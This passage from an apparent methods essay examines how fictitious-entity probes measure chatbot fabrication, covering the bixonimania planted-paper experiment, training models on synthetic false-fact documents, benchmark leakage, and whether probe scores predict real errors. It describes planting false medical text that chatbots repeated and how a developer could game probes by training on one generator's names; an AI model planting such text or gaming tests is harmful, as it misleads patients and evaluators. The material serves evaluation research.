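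Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made chatbots treat the condition as more credible. That is plausible, but the article came out in November 2024, seven months after the answers from Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT, so it can't explain how the condition first got into those answers. The preprint server has since taken down both papers.

### Repeating a planted description

The bixonimania experiment mainly tested whether chatbots repeat planted text, though it is often described as a test of whether they make things up. A fictitious-entity probe uses a name that nothing has been written about, whereas Gemini's claim about blue light matched the planted text. By Bang and colleagues' definition, repeating such text is a factual error, not a hallucination.

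The answers that mentioned the name unprompted are the strongest evidence of this uptake, because a chatbot asked about pink eyelids would be very unlikely to produce the same invented word by chance. If asked "What is bixonimania?", it could just invent a description. Copilot's remark is weaker evidence, because a model could call any unfamiliar condition intriguing and rare without having read about it.

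It is less clear how the text reached the chatbots. Osmanovic Thunström emphasizes Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that developers use for training, but she also mentions that chatbots take in information from the internet in real time. Web search is the likelier route for at least some of the early answers, because at most a few months separated the first posts from the April answers, and developers usually take longer than that to collect data, train a model and release it.

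A second invented condition would have separated uptake of the planted text from fabrication. The team could have made up another name of the same kind, published nothing about it, and asked the same questions about both. If a chatbot described the planted condition in 80% of its answers and the unplanted one in 30%, the ordinary fabrication rate would be 30%, and the planted text would account for roughly the other 50 points.

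Bixonimania is now useless as a probe because it has its own Wikipedia page and many news stories explain that it is fake. A model from late 2026 that calls it a hoax is probably repeating one of these sources. The text available in 2024 had the opposite effect, making models more likely to describe the condition as real.

### The ethics of planting text

Osmanovic Thunström consulted physicians and patients to make the experiment as harmless as possible. Choosing a minor complaint probably helped, as did the jokes, which gave careful readers a reason to distrust the papers. But people who asked a chatbot about sore eyes had not agreed to take part, and some may have been told that they had the condition. The false papers also entered the medical literature. Banchhor and colleagues were responsible for checking their references, but they could not have cited this one if the team had not planted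 it.

Some copies and citations of the preprints, and models trained on them, remained after the preprints were removed. Osmanovic Thunström also warns that others could use the same method maliciously. Anyone repeating the experiment with a serious disease or an invented treatment would need a much stronger justification, because a patient might delay real care.

Testers can avoid most of these risks by privately training an open model on planted documents, or by giving a chatbot a private search index that contains them. These methods show whether a model accepts false text once it has it, but not how fast text spreads across the real web, which the bixonimania experiment was partly meant to test. A tester who only wants to measure a fabrication rate has no reason to plant documents.

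### Effects on names that nobody leaked

Private training of this kind has shown that false documents can also change how a model treats invented things that the documents never mention. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, from November 2026, includes an experiment with 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025. The researchers generated 10,000 synthetic documents for each false fact, such as New York City being the capital of Canada, and trained each copy on documents that asserted one of these facts.

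They then asked each copy whether various things were real or fictional, and compared the probabilities of the two words as the next word of the answer:

$$p(e) = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{real}) + P(\text{fictional})}$$

$p(e)$ was averaged over three wordings of the question and three system prompts. The separation is the average $p(e)$ for 24 real entities minus the average for 24 matching invented ones, so a perfect score is 1. The models had never seen the invented names.

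| Version of Qwen3-8B | Real things | Invented things | Separation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 (0.848 to 0.995) |
| Trained on one false fact, average of 25 copies | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 (0.534 to 0.705) |
| Trained on 1,025 false facts, each stated in a tag before its documents | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 (0.755 to 0.916) |

The copies' separation fell because they accepted fictitious entities as real more often. Scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem.

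The version with tags kept more of the separation despite training on far more false facts. The model may have learned to limit the false claims to prompts that contain the tag. But this version also trained on ordinary conversations and some documents about true facts, so the tag may not be the only reason.

New names can't and shouldn't correct for this kind of damage. If training has made a model more credulous in general, a higher rate on new names is an accurate result. But the study doesn't show that a leaked test set has the same effect, because each copy was trained intensively on documents about a single falsehood, whereas a leaked list might be a few pages among billions. The study also measured only the probability of one word, not whether the copies would describe the invented things.

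### Making new names for each test

The simplest protection against leaked names is to make new ones. Bang and colleagues generated three separate sets of 650 invented names, each set containing 300 businesses, 300 events and 50 product brands. They report that the models' rankings stayed consistent across the sets.

This is good evidence that the broad order doesn't depend on a particular list, but some models were too close to rank reliably. For example, Claude 3 Haiku accepted 10.4% of these names and Qwen2.5-14B accepted 11.2%. If both had a true rate of 10%, their results on two sets of 650 names would typically differ by one or two percentage points by chance, which is enough to reverse their order.

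They also checked whether the ranking depended on which models invented the names. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude 3 Sonnet as one of the three name generators did not change the ranking of Llama-3.1-405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet. This is weaker evidence, because three models can be ranked in only six ways and these three were already far apart in the main results, at 2%, 19% and 13% respectively.

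A regenerated set stays comparable only if its composition stays the same. For questions about real subjects, Bang and colleagues drew 500 Wikipedia pages from each of ten levels of prominence every time. The share of questions a model declined had an average standard deviation of 0.64 percentage points over three runs. With 5,000 questions, chance alone would produce about 0.5, so the new questions added very little variation. A tester making new invented names can similarly fix the number of names in each category, the templates and the spread of token lengths.

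Without such controls, rates may drift, which is one possible reason Qwen2.5-7B did worse on Guo and Tan's new names than on the original HalluLens names.

Jung and Gonen designed their PhantomBench pipeline for the same purpose, and users can supply real terms from any field as input. They plan to release both the pipeline and the benchmark. This will expose the benchmark's 62,411 names, so the pipeline will probably stay useful longer than the list.

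A public generator has its own weakness, because its names share a style. A developer could use it to produce a million names and train a model to decline questions about them. The model would then do well on fresh names from that generator without becoming any better at recognizing unfamiliar names of other kinds. "Ungameable", the word Bang and colleagues use for their regenerated Wikipedia questions, would therefore be too strong for invented names. A second generator that the tester keeps private makes this kind of training less effective.

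### Repeating a test when the names change

Bang and colleagues acknowledge that changing the test set conflicts with reproducibility. If every tester uses different names, nobody can rerun exactly the same test, and a change in the rate may come from the names instead of the model. Keeping the list secret forever protects the names but forces readers to trust the tester. A better arrangement is to keep the list secret for a time and commit to it in advance:

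1. Publish the generator's code, but choose its seed at random and keep it private. The seed is the number that determines the program's random choices, so the same code and seed always produce the same names.
2. Generate the names, check that they belong to nothing real, and freeze the list.
3. Publish a cryptographic hash of the file before running any model. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct a long, unpredictable file from it.
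4. Run the test, then publish the rates, the templates, the settings and a few example names. Treat those examples as used up.
5. When a new list is ready, release the old list and its seed. Anyone can then compute the hash and confirm that the list is the one the tester committed to.
6. Retire the released names. They remain valid for checking results on older models, but not for testing models trained after the release.

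The seed has to be hard to guess. If it is a number below a million, anyone can run the public generator with every possible seed and find the list that matches the hash. A random 128-bit seed makes this impractical. Hashing each name separately is also unsafe, because anyone can try every combination from a small pool of name parts. The tester should hash the whole file with a long random string added.

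A hash proves that the list hasn't changed, but not that it was the only one. A tester could commit to ten lists and reveal only the one that gave the most convenient result. If testers number their commitments publicly, readers can ask about the other nine. If a language model proposed the names, the seed may not reproduce them, so the saved file is the only reliable record.

Even a secret list reaches the companies whose models the tester uses. Some providers keep users' prompts and train on them, depending on the service and its settings. A tester should turn off prompt storage and training where possible, and treat names typed into a consumer app without those protections as exposed.

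The tester can compare results across years by running the same open model on every new list. Suppose it fabricates on 12% of this year's names and 17% of next year's. The model hasn't changed, so next year's list is probably harder, and a similar rise for a commercial model wouldn't mean that it had got worse. The judge model also has to stay available. TruthfulQA's original judge depended on a model that OpenAI has since withdrawn, so nobody can repeat that scoring exactly.

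### Testing for leakage

A tester who suspects that a model has learned a published list can compare the model's results on that list with its results on a fresh list from the same generator. For example, the hospital could test a new assistant on 200 published drug names and 200 fresh ones, using the same questions, settings and checks.

| List | Names | Fabrications | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 200 | 4 | 2% |
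| Fresh | 200 | 18 | 9% |

The gap is 7 percentage points. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates, its 95% confidence interval is

$$(p_2 - p_1) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{200} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{200}} = 0.07 \pm 0.044$$

This gives a range of about 3 to 11 points. The formula can be unreliable with only four fabrications, but a version based on Wilson intervals gives nearly the same range, 2.6 to 11.9. The gap is therefore probably not due to chance, and the hospital should report 9% as the assistant's fabrication rate.

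The assistant fabricated on only 4 of the 200 published names, when it would normally do so on about 18. If the whole gap comes from the assistant having learned that these names are fake, leakage prevented about 14 of 18 fabrications, or 78%.

The gap could also arise without leakage. The fresh list may contain names of real drugs that the hospital's checks missed, perhaps because the drugs are new. There are only 18 fabrications, so a pharmacist can look up every name. An answer that calls a published name "part of a hospital's test" would show that the assistant had been exposed to the list.

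A model released before the hospital published its list makes a good control, as long as it has no search tool. It can't have learned the published names, so its fabrication rates on the two lists should be similar. Suppose this older model fabricates on 22 of the published names (11%) and 24 of the fresh ones (12%). Subtracting its 1-point gap from the new assistant's 7-point gap gives an estimated leakage effect of 6 points.

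That estimate is less certain than the original gap because it combines the errors of four rates. If those errors are independent, its 95% interval runs from about −2 to 14 points, so the true difference could be zero. With 800 names in each list and the same rates, the interval would run from about 2 to 10 points. A tester who expects to need this control should plan a larger test.

More fabrication on the published names than on freshly generated ones suggests that the model has learned false descriptions of the published names. The tester can check this by comparing the model's answers with those in published data files. If three separate answers give torimadine the same unusual dose as an old transcript, the model probably learned the dose from that transcript.

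Finding no gap is only weak evidence that a list is clean. Some names may have leaked with a label and others with a false description, and the two effects can cancel out. A model trained on the generator's output would also score well on both lists. To check for this, the tester can add names from a private generator and test both the older and newer models on them. If the newer model improves greatly on names from the public generator but hardly at all on the private ones, it has probably learned the public generator's style.

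## Whether probe results predict fabrication on real questions

A tester can keep the names secret, check each one and score the answers carefully, and the resulting fabrication rate will still describe only invented names. Most people who read it want to know about real questions. Three claims connect the two, and the hospital's drug test shows how they differ:

- Ranking: the assistant that invents fewer doses for nonexistent drugs also gives fewer false doses for real ones.
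- Level: an assistant that invents doses for 15% of nonexistent drugs also gives false doses in about 15% of its answers to staff.
- Improvement: if the developer retrains the assistant and its rate on invented drugs falls from 15% to 5%, staff will get fewer false doses.

A hospital choosing between two assistants only needs probe results to show which one fabricates less on real questions. If it is deciding whether any assistant is safe enough to use, it needs them to predict how often each one fabricates. A developer who trains a model to do well on a probe is relying on the improvement carrying over to real questions. The evidence is fairly good that probes can separate models that are far apart, but poor that they predict how often a model fabricates. There is little evidence that improvement on a probe carries over.

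### Abstention on invented and rare names

The main evidence in favor of probes comes from PhantomBench. Jung and Gonen asked eight models the same four kinds of question about invented, rare and common concepts. They calculated abstention rates for each combination of model, kind of question, and concept type (term or entity), which gave 64 settings. Across these settings, abstention on invented concepts had a correlation of 0.755 with abstention on rare concepts, but only 0.322 with abstention on common ones.

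When the models abstained, most of them also used about the same mix of doubts, suggested corrections and requests for context for invented concepts as for rare ones, but a noticeably different mix for common ones. Jung and Gonen conclude that invented concepts can stand in for rare ones. Brzezinka's finding that obscure and invented athletes looked fairly similar inside the Bielik models is consistent with this.

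However, the comparison counts abstentions, not errors. Suppose two models each abstain on 40% of rare terms. One describes 50% of the terms correctly and 10% wrongly, and the other does the reverse. They would look identical in this analysis, although the second makes five times as many errors. The correlation is therefore evidence that models are about equally willing to answer in the two cases, but it does not directly measure how often their answers about rare concepts are false.

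Pooling the settings is another problem, because part of the correlation may come from the questions and not the models. Here is a made-up example with three models and two kinds of question:

| Question | Model | Abstention on invented names | Abstention on rare names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | A | 95% | 60% |
| Does it exist? | B | 90% | 70% |
| Does it exist? | C | 85% | 65% |
| What does it mean? | A | 65% | 30% |
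| What does it mean? | B | 60% | 40% |
| What does it mean? | C | 55% | 35% |

The correlation is 0.90 over all six rows but −0.5 within each kind of question, where the model that abstains most on invented names abstains least on rare ones. The pooled correlation is high only because every model abstains more when asked whether something exists, so using it to choose a model would lead to a bad choice.

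The weak correlation for common concepts partly answers this objection, since it came from the same questions and models. But the questions probably affect common concepts differently. It is easy to say what a common term means, while the question of when it originated may have no good answer. With invented terms, the question about meaning produces the most fabrication. Many of the models also rarely abstained on common concepts, which leaves less variation to correlate.

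Eight models are also too few for a precise estimate. If the 64 settings were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from 0.63 to 0.84. If they contained only as much information as eight independent results, it would run from 0.11 to 0.95. The right interval is somewhere between these two. Calculating a separate correlation for each kind of question would remove the effect of the questions, but each correlation would use only eight models.

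### Invented and niche items in HalluHard

The strongest evidence against using probes to estimate the level of fabrication on real questions comes from *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026). Most of its benchmark consists of long conversations, but the paper also reports a controlled experiment with 350 short questions. The questions on art and research covered both invented and niche items. The niche artworks were by lesser-known artists in local galleries, and the niche papers had fewer than 50 citations. Another 150 questions asked about obscure or invented facts in geography, history and science.

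In both art and research, the models abstained more often on invented items than on niche real ones, where they hallucinated more. Fan and colleagues plot the rates and describe the gap as pronounced. A model's hallucination rate on invented papers would therefore have underestimated its rate on little-cited real papers.

Their explanation is that the training data contains no consistent information about an invented item but often contains a little about a niche one. Niche items therefore put the model in what they call a "dangerous middle zone", where it has too little information to answer reliably but enough to guess right occasionally. Training and testing often reward such guesses. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* similarly says that most public scoreboards rank models by accuracy, so a wrong answer scores no worse than an abstention.

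The explanation is plausible, and it resembles the account Bang and colleagues gave for shops and events in moderately prominent places. But the experiment doesn't test it directly. A better test would use papers with zero, ten, a hundred and several thousand citations, along with invented papers. If the explanation is right, false answers should become more common as traces of a paper appear, then less common once the model has enough information about it.

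Some of the invented names in the experiment may have been easy to spot. "Mount Everbriar" sounds like a place in a fantasy novel, and the invented artwork "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" has a much grander title than "Surface 6", a real work by Abir Karmakar. Fan and colleagues say that they used the same question templates for real and invented items, but their example question about "Surface 6" is about its dimensions, while the one about the invented work is about which gallery represents it. Neither wording is among the five art templates in their appendix. More convincing names and strictly matched questions might have given a smaller gap.

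Probes and real questions also differ in what counts as an error. Any specific answer about an invented paper is wrong, but a model can get a real paper's year wrong because it has confused the paper with another, which is a failure of memory that no probe is designed to measure.

### The same order at different levels

The PhantomBench and HalluHard results are compatible because a probe could rank models correctly and still badly underestimate their errors. For example, if every model abstains 30 percentage points less on niche items than on invented ones, the correlation stays the same.

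Some older results show this with real numbers. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, tested 14 models on nine tasks. In one, a kind of hybrid probe, they asked about a famous meeting between two people whose lives never overlapped, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. In another task, they asked for biographies of real people and checked each stated fact. Five of the models gave these results:

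| Model (2023 or 2024) | Answers that accepted an invented meeting | False or unsupported facts in biographies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 17% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7% | 45% |
| Llama 2 13B | 27% | 51% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 52% |

Both columns put all ten pairs of models in the same order, but the levels don't match. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B differ by 3 percentage points on meetings and 28 on biographies, while Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B differ by 41 points on meetings and 1 on biographies. The second column could not have been predicted from the first, even after allowing for a constant difference.

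The perfect agreement comes from picking five models that happen to rank in the same order on both measures. Llama 2 7B never accepted an invented meeting, yet 51% of the facts in its biographies were false or unsupported. Falcon 40B accepted 78% of the invented meetings and did about as well on biographies as Llama 2 7B. Over all 14 models, the rank correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.63 (1 means identical orders and 0 means no relationship). With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.87, and it should be wider still because many of them belong to the same families.

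This moderately supports the claim about ranking, but the judge for the meetings agreed with human labels on only 83 of 100 sampled cases, so small differences in that column mean little. The task also includes no real meetings as controls.

Ravichander and colleagues also found that larger models did better on most tasks that called for an answer, but not consistently better on tasks that called for a refusal. In biographies, 51% of the claims made by the Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters were false, compared with 34% for the one with 70 billion. But when asked for more items than exist, such as two continents with a "v" in their names, the larger model answered 80% of the time and the smaller one 50%. Ranking the two models by these refusals would have put the smaller one first, even though it made more mistakes about real people.

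### Why a level doesn't carry over

A single probe score can't predict hallucination rates on every test of real questions, because similar models can have very different rates on different tests. Fan and colleagues note that rates on LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented topics, can fall to around 1% for the GPT-5 family without web search. On HalluHard, the rate for GPT-5-thinking, a 2025 model, was 64.8%. HalluHard's conversations cover law, research, medicine and programming, and models have to cite a source for each factual claim. The test scores whole responses in programming and individual claims in the other fields, where a claim counts as a hallucination if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it.

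Web search also changes hallucination rates and can reverse the ranking of models. Without search, the rate on HalluHard was 60.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 53.8% for GPT-5.2-thinking, both from late 2025. With search, it was 30.2% for Claude and 38.2% for GPT. The better choice therefore depends on whether the user's product can search, and a probe run without search would poorly predict how often a product with search fabricates.

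HalluHard also shows that a probe about invented papers can't detect a much more common error, false details about real sources. When Claude Opus 4.5 answered research questions without search, 38.6% of its claims had a reference that failed the check, but 83.9% had content that the cited source didn't support. The figures for GPT-5.2-thinking were 28.1% and 73.8%. The probe is closest to the reference check, because both test whether a model treats a nonexistent source as real.

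Models make errors in conversations that single-question tests don't measure. In research, law and medicine, the hallucination rate rose over the three turns of each conversation. In programming it fell, perhaps because later requests were narrower. Depending on the model, between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn of the research conversations reappeared later, which suggests that models build on their own mistakes.

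Answer length also matters. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs’ Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) describes models that correctly answer when Einstein was born but fail to give the same date when writing about his life. Fan and colleagues found that models abstained far more often on their short questions than on open-ended ones. The hospital's assistant could decline to give a dose for an invented drug but still include false doses in the long treatment summaries it writes for staff.

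Error rates also vary by subject. *GhostCite* (2026) measured how often models produced invalid citations in different areas of computer science. DeepSeek, the best model overall, had a rate of 2.6% in computer vision and 52.5% in another area. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports rates of 26.6% for language processing and AI, 39.4% for biomedicine, 41.8% for climate and environmental science, and 50.1% for structural engineering. It attributes the differences to how much of each field's literature is in the training data. The pattern fits that explanation, although the fields may differ in other ways. An engineering firm and an AI laboratory using the same model could therefore need very different estimates of its error rate.

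Matching test questions to real use can make estimates of how often a model fabricates somewhat more reliable. If the hospital wants to estimate how often staff will get false doses, it should test real drugs in the proportions that staff ask about them, with the same wording, length and search settings as in actual use. The invented drugs then show one way the assistant can fail, but don't provide the estimate.

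### Whether a better probe score means better answers

A developer may lower a model's fabrication rate on the probes without reducing fabrication on real questions, for example by training the model on names from a single public generator. Making the model abstain more often on unfamiliar topics would reduce errors about niche entities, but it would also lose some correct answers.

OpenAI's figures for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions about real subjects, show that the trade-off can be worthwhile.

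| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model gave 2 fewer right answers per 100 questions and 49 fewer wrong ones. Nearly all of its extra abstentions were therefore on questions the older model would have got wrong. But the models differ in many ways besides their readiness to abstain, and the change did not come from training on invented names. The figures show that abstention can bring large gains on real questions, but they don't show that a better probe score will lead to those gains.

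*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) comes closer to an experiment, because it changed the prompt and kept the models the same. Telling the models they could abstain reduced fabricated citations for every type of question in the study, including answerable questions and a type for which the correct response was to refuse. Training might not have the same effect as a prompt. The lower fabrication rate also doesn't measure how many useful answers the models stopped giving.

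Training on probes may not carry over fully to real questions, because errors about real things have other causes. Ravichander and colleagues searched public collections of training text for the sources of models' false statements. The correct college was often in the text when models named the wrong one for a US senator, but when models described invented meetings between two people, the two names rarely appeared in the same document. Teaching a model to decline when it has no information may therefore not reduce errors about facts that it saw in training but failed to recall.

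Software shows a third pattern, in which the nonexistent names may well be familiar to the model. Of 29 nonexistent Python packages that Llama 3 70B used, 21 (72%) appeared somewhere in a large web collection that the researchers took as a likely source of its training data. Some were names of local files or parts of other packages. Better recognition of unfamiliar names might therefore not prevent these errors.

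Training a model to abstain on invented names will probably transfer only partly to real questions. It should help most with entities that barely appear in the training data, and least with well-known subjects that the model misremembers. This is a guess based on the mechanisms involved, but it would be easy to test.

### How often users name things that don't exist

A low fabrication rate on a probe would matter more in itself if people often asked about nonexistent things by accident. They might misremember a title, misspell a drug's name or copy a false reference from another chatbot.

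Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) came close to measuring this in *WILDHALLUCINATIONS*. They extracted proper names from one million conversations between users and chatbots, searched the web for each, and tested 15 models on about 7,900 of them. Of these names, 52% had no Wikipedia page, so users evidently do ask about the kind of niche entity that tests based on Wikipedia leave out. In one comparison, all eight models did worse on entities without a page, and the models without web search did worse on rarer names.

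Zhao and colleagues removed names for which the search found no usable web page, and they don't say how many they removed. Most of the nonexistent things that users named would have been among these. Even a count of the removed names would give only an upper estimate of the nonexistent things, because it would also include private people, characters from users' own stories, and real things whose pages were behind a paywall. Someone would have to read the conversations to separate these from users' honest mistakes.

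A made-up example shows why the count matters. Suppose staff ask an assistant 10,000 questions:

| What the question names | Questions | Share of answers with false details | Answers with false details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something nonexistent | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| A niche entity | 2,000 | 30% | 600 |
| A well-known entity | 7,950 | 2% | 159 |

Of the 769 answers that contain false details, only 10 are about nonexistent things, so halving the fabrication rate on nonexistent things would prevent 5 false answers. If the same training also lowered the rate on niche entities from 30% to 25%, it would prevent another 100. Almost all the benefit of a better probe score would then come from its effect on niche entities. If users named nonexistent things in 1,000 of the 10,000 questions, halving the fabrication rate on those questions would prevent 100 false answers instead of 5.

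WildHallucinations also ranks models differently depending on how abstentions are treated, so it is unclear which ranking a probe should predict. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest share of stated facts supported by web sources, with 93.4% against 92.3% for GPT-4o, but it answered only 73% of the questions, while GPT-4o answered 95%. On the 5,891 entities that all of the top five models described, GPT-4o was ahead, with 95.1% against 93.7% for Haiku. GPT-4o also did better when only answers with no errors counted as successes and abstentions counted as failures.

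A user who needs every statement to be true might prefer Haiku, and one who wants as many correct answers as possible might prefer GPT-4o. A probe could predict one of these rankings but not the other, so a validity study has to choose which one to test before collecting results. The differences between the models are also small compared with the automatic checker's errors. When the researchers reviewed facts the checker had marked as unsupported, they found that between 19% and 27% were not mistakes by the model.

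### A study that could settle the question

The published comparisons use few models, mostly old ones, and none compares probe results with a representative sample of what people ask. A better study would need to do the following:

1. Test at least 30 models available in late 2026, from as many developers as possible. If the correlation turned out to be 0.75, a sample of 30 independent models would give a 95% interval from about 0.53 to 0.87. Eight would leave it almost unknown.
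2. Make fresh invented names in several subjects, using two unrelated generators. Add niche and well-known real names from the same subjects, and put them all into the same questions.
3. Draw a random sample of real user questions, with permission and with personal details removed. Keep the names that have no web page, and have people work out which of them refer to nothing real. This would also give the missing estimate of how often users name nonexistent things.
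4. Run every model with search off and on, and have people check a sample of the judge's decisions. Record right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately for the real questions.
5. Compare rankings within each kind of question, so that differences between questions can't produce the correlation. Report how often the probe picks the better of two models, especially when their probe results are close.
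6. Test levels by using half the models to work out how probe rates relate to error rates in use, then predicting the error rates of the other half. Publish the typical size of the mistakes in percentage points.
7. Train copies of several open models to abstain on names from one generator. Test them on names from the other generator and on the user questions, and count how many right answers they lose for each wrong one they avoid.

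The study should also compare the probe with simpler predictors, such as the model's size, its release date or its score on a short test of real facts. Probe results might correlate well with errors in real use just because newer models tend to do better overall. If a score on 200 real questions predicts those errors equally well, a tester who only wants a prediction should use the real questions.

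Developers could do much of this already, because they have the conversations. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and a judge model that could search the web to measure the share of claims with a factual error and the share of responses with at least one major error. Running a fresh probe on the same versions of the model would take little extra work. If a developer published both results for every release, the comparison would grow with each model, but it would cover only that company's models and users. Outsiders would still need a sample of questions that they could check themselves.
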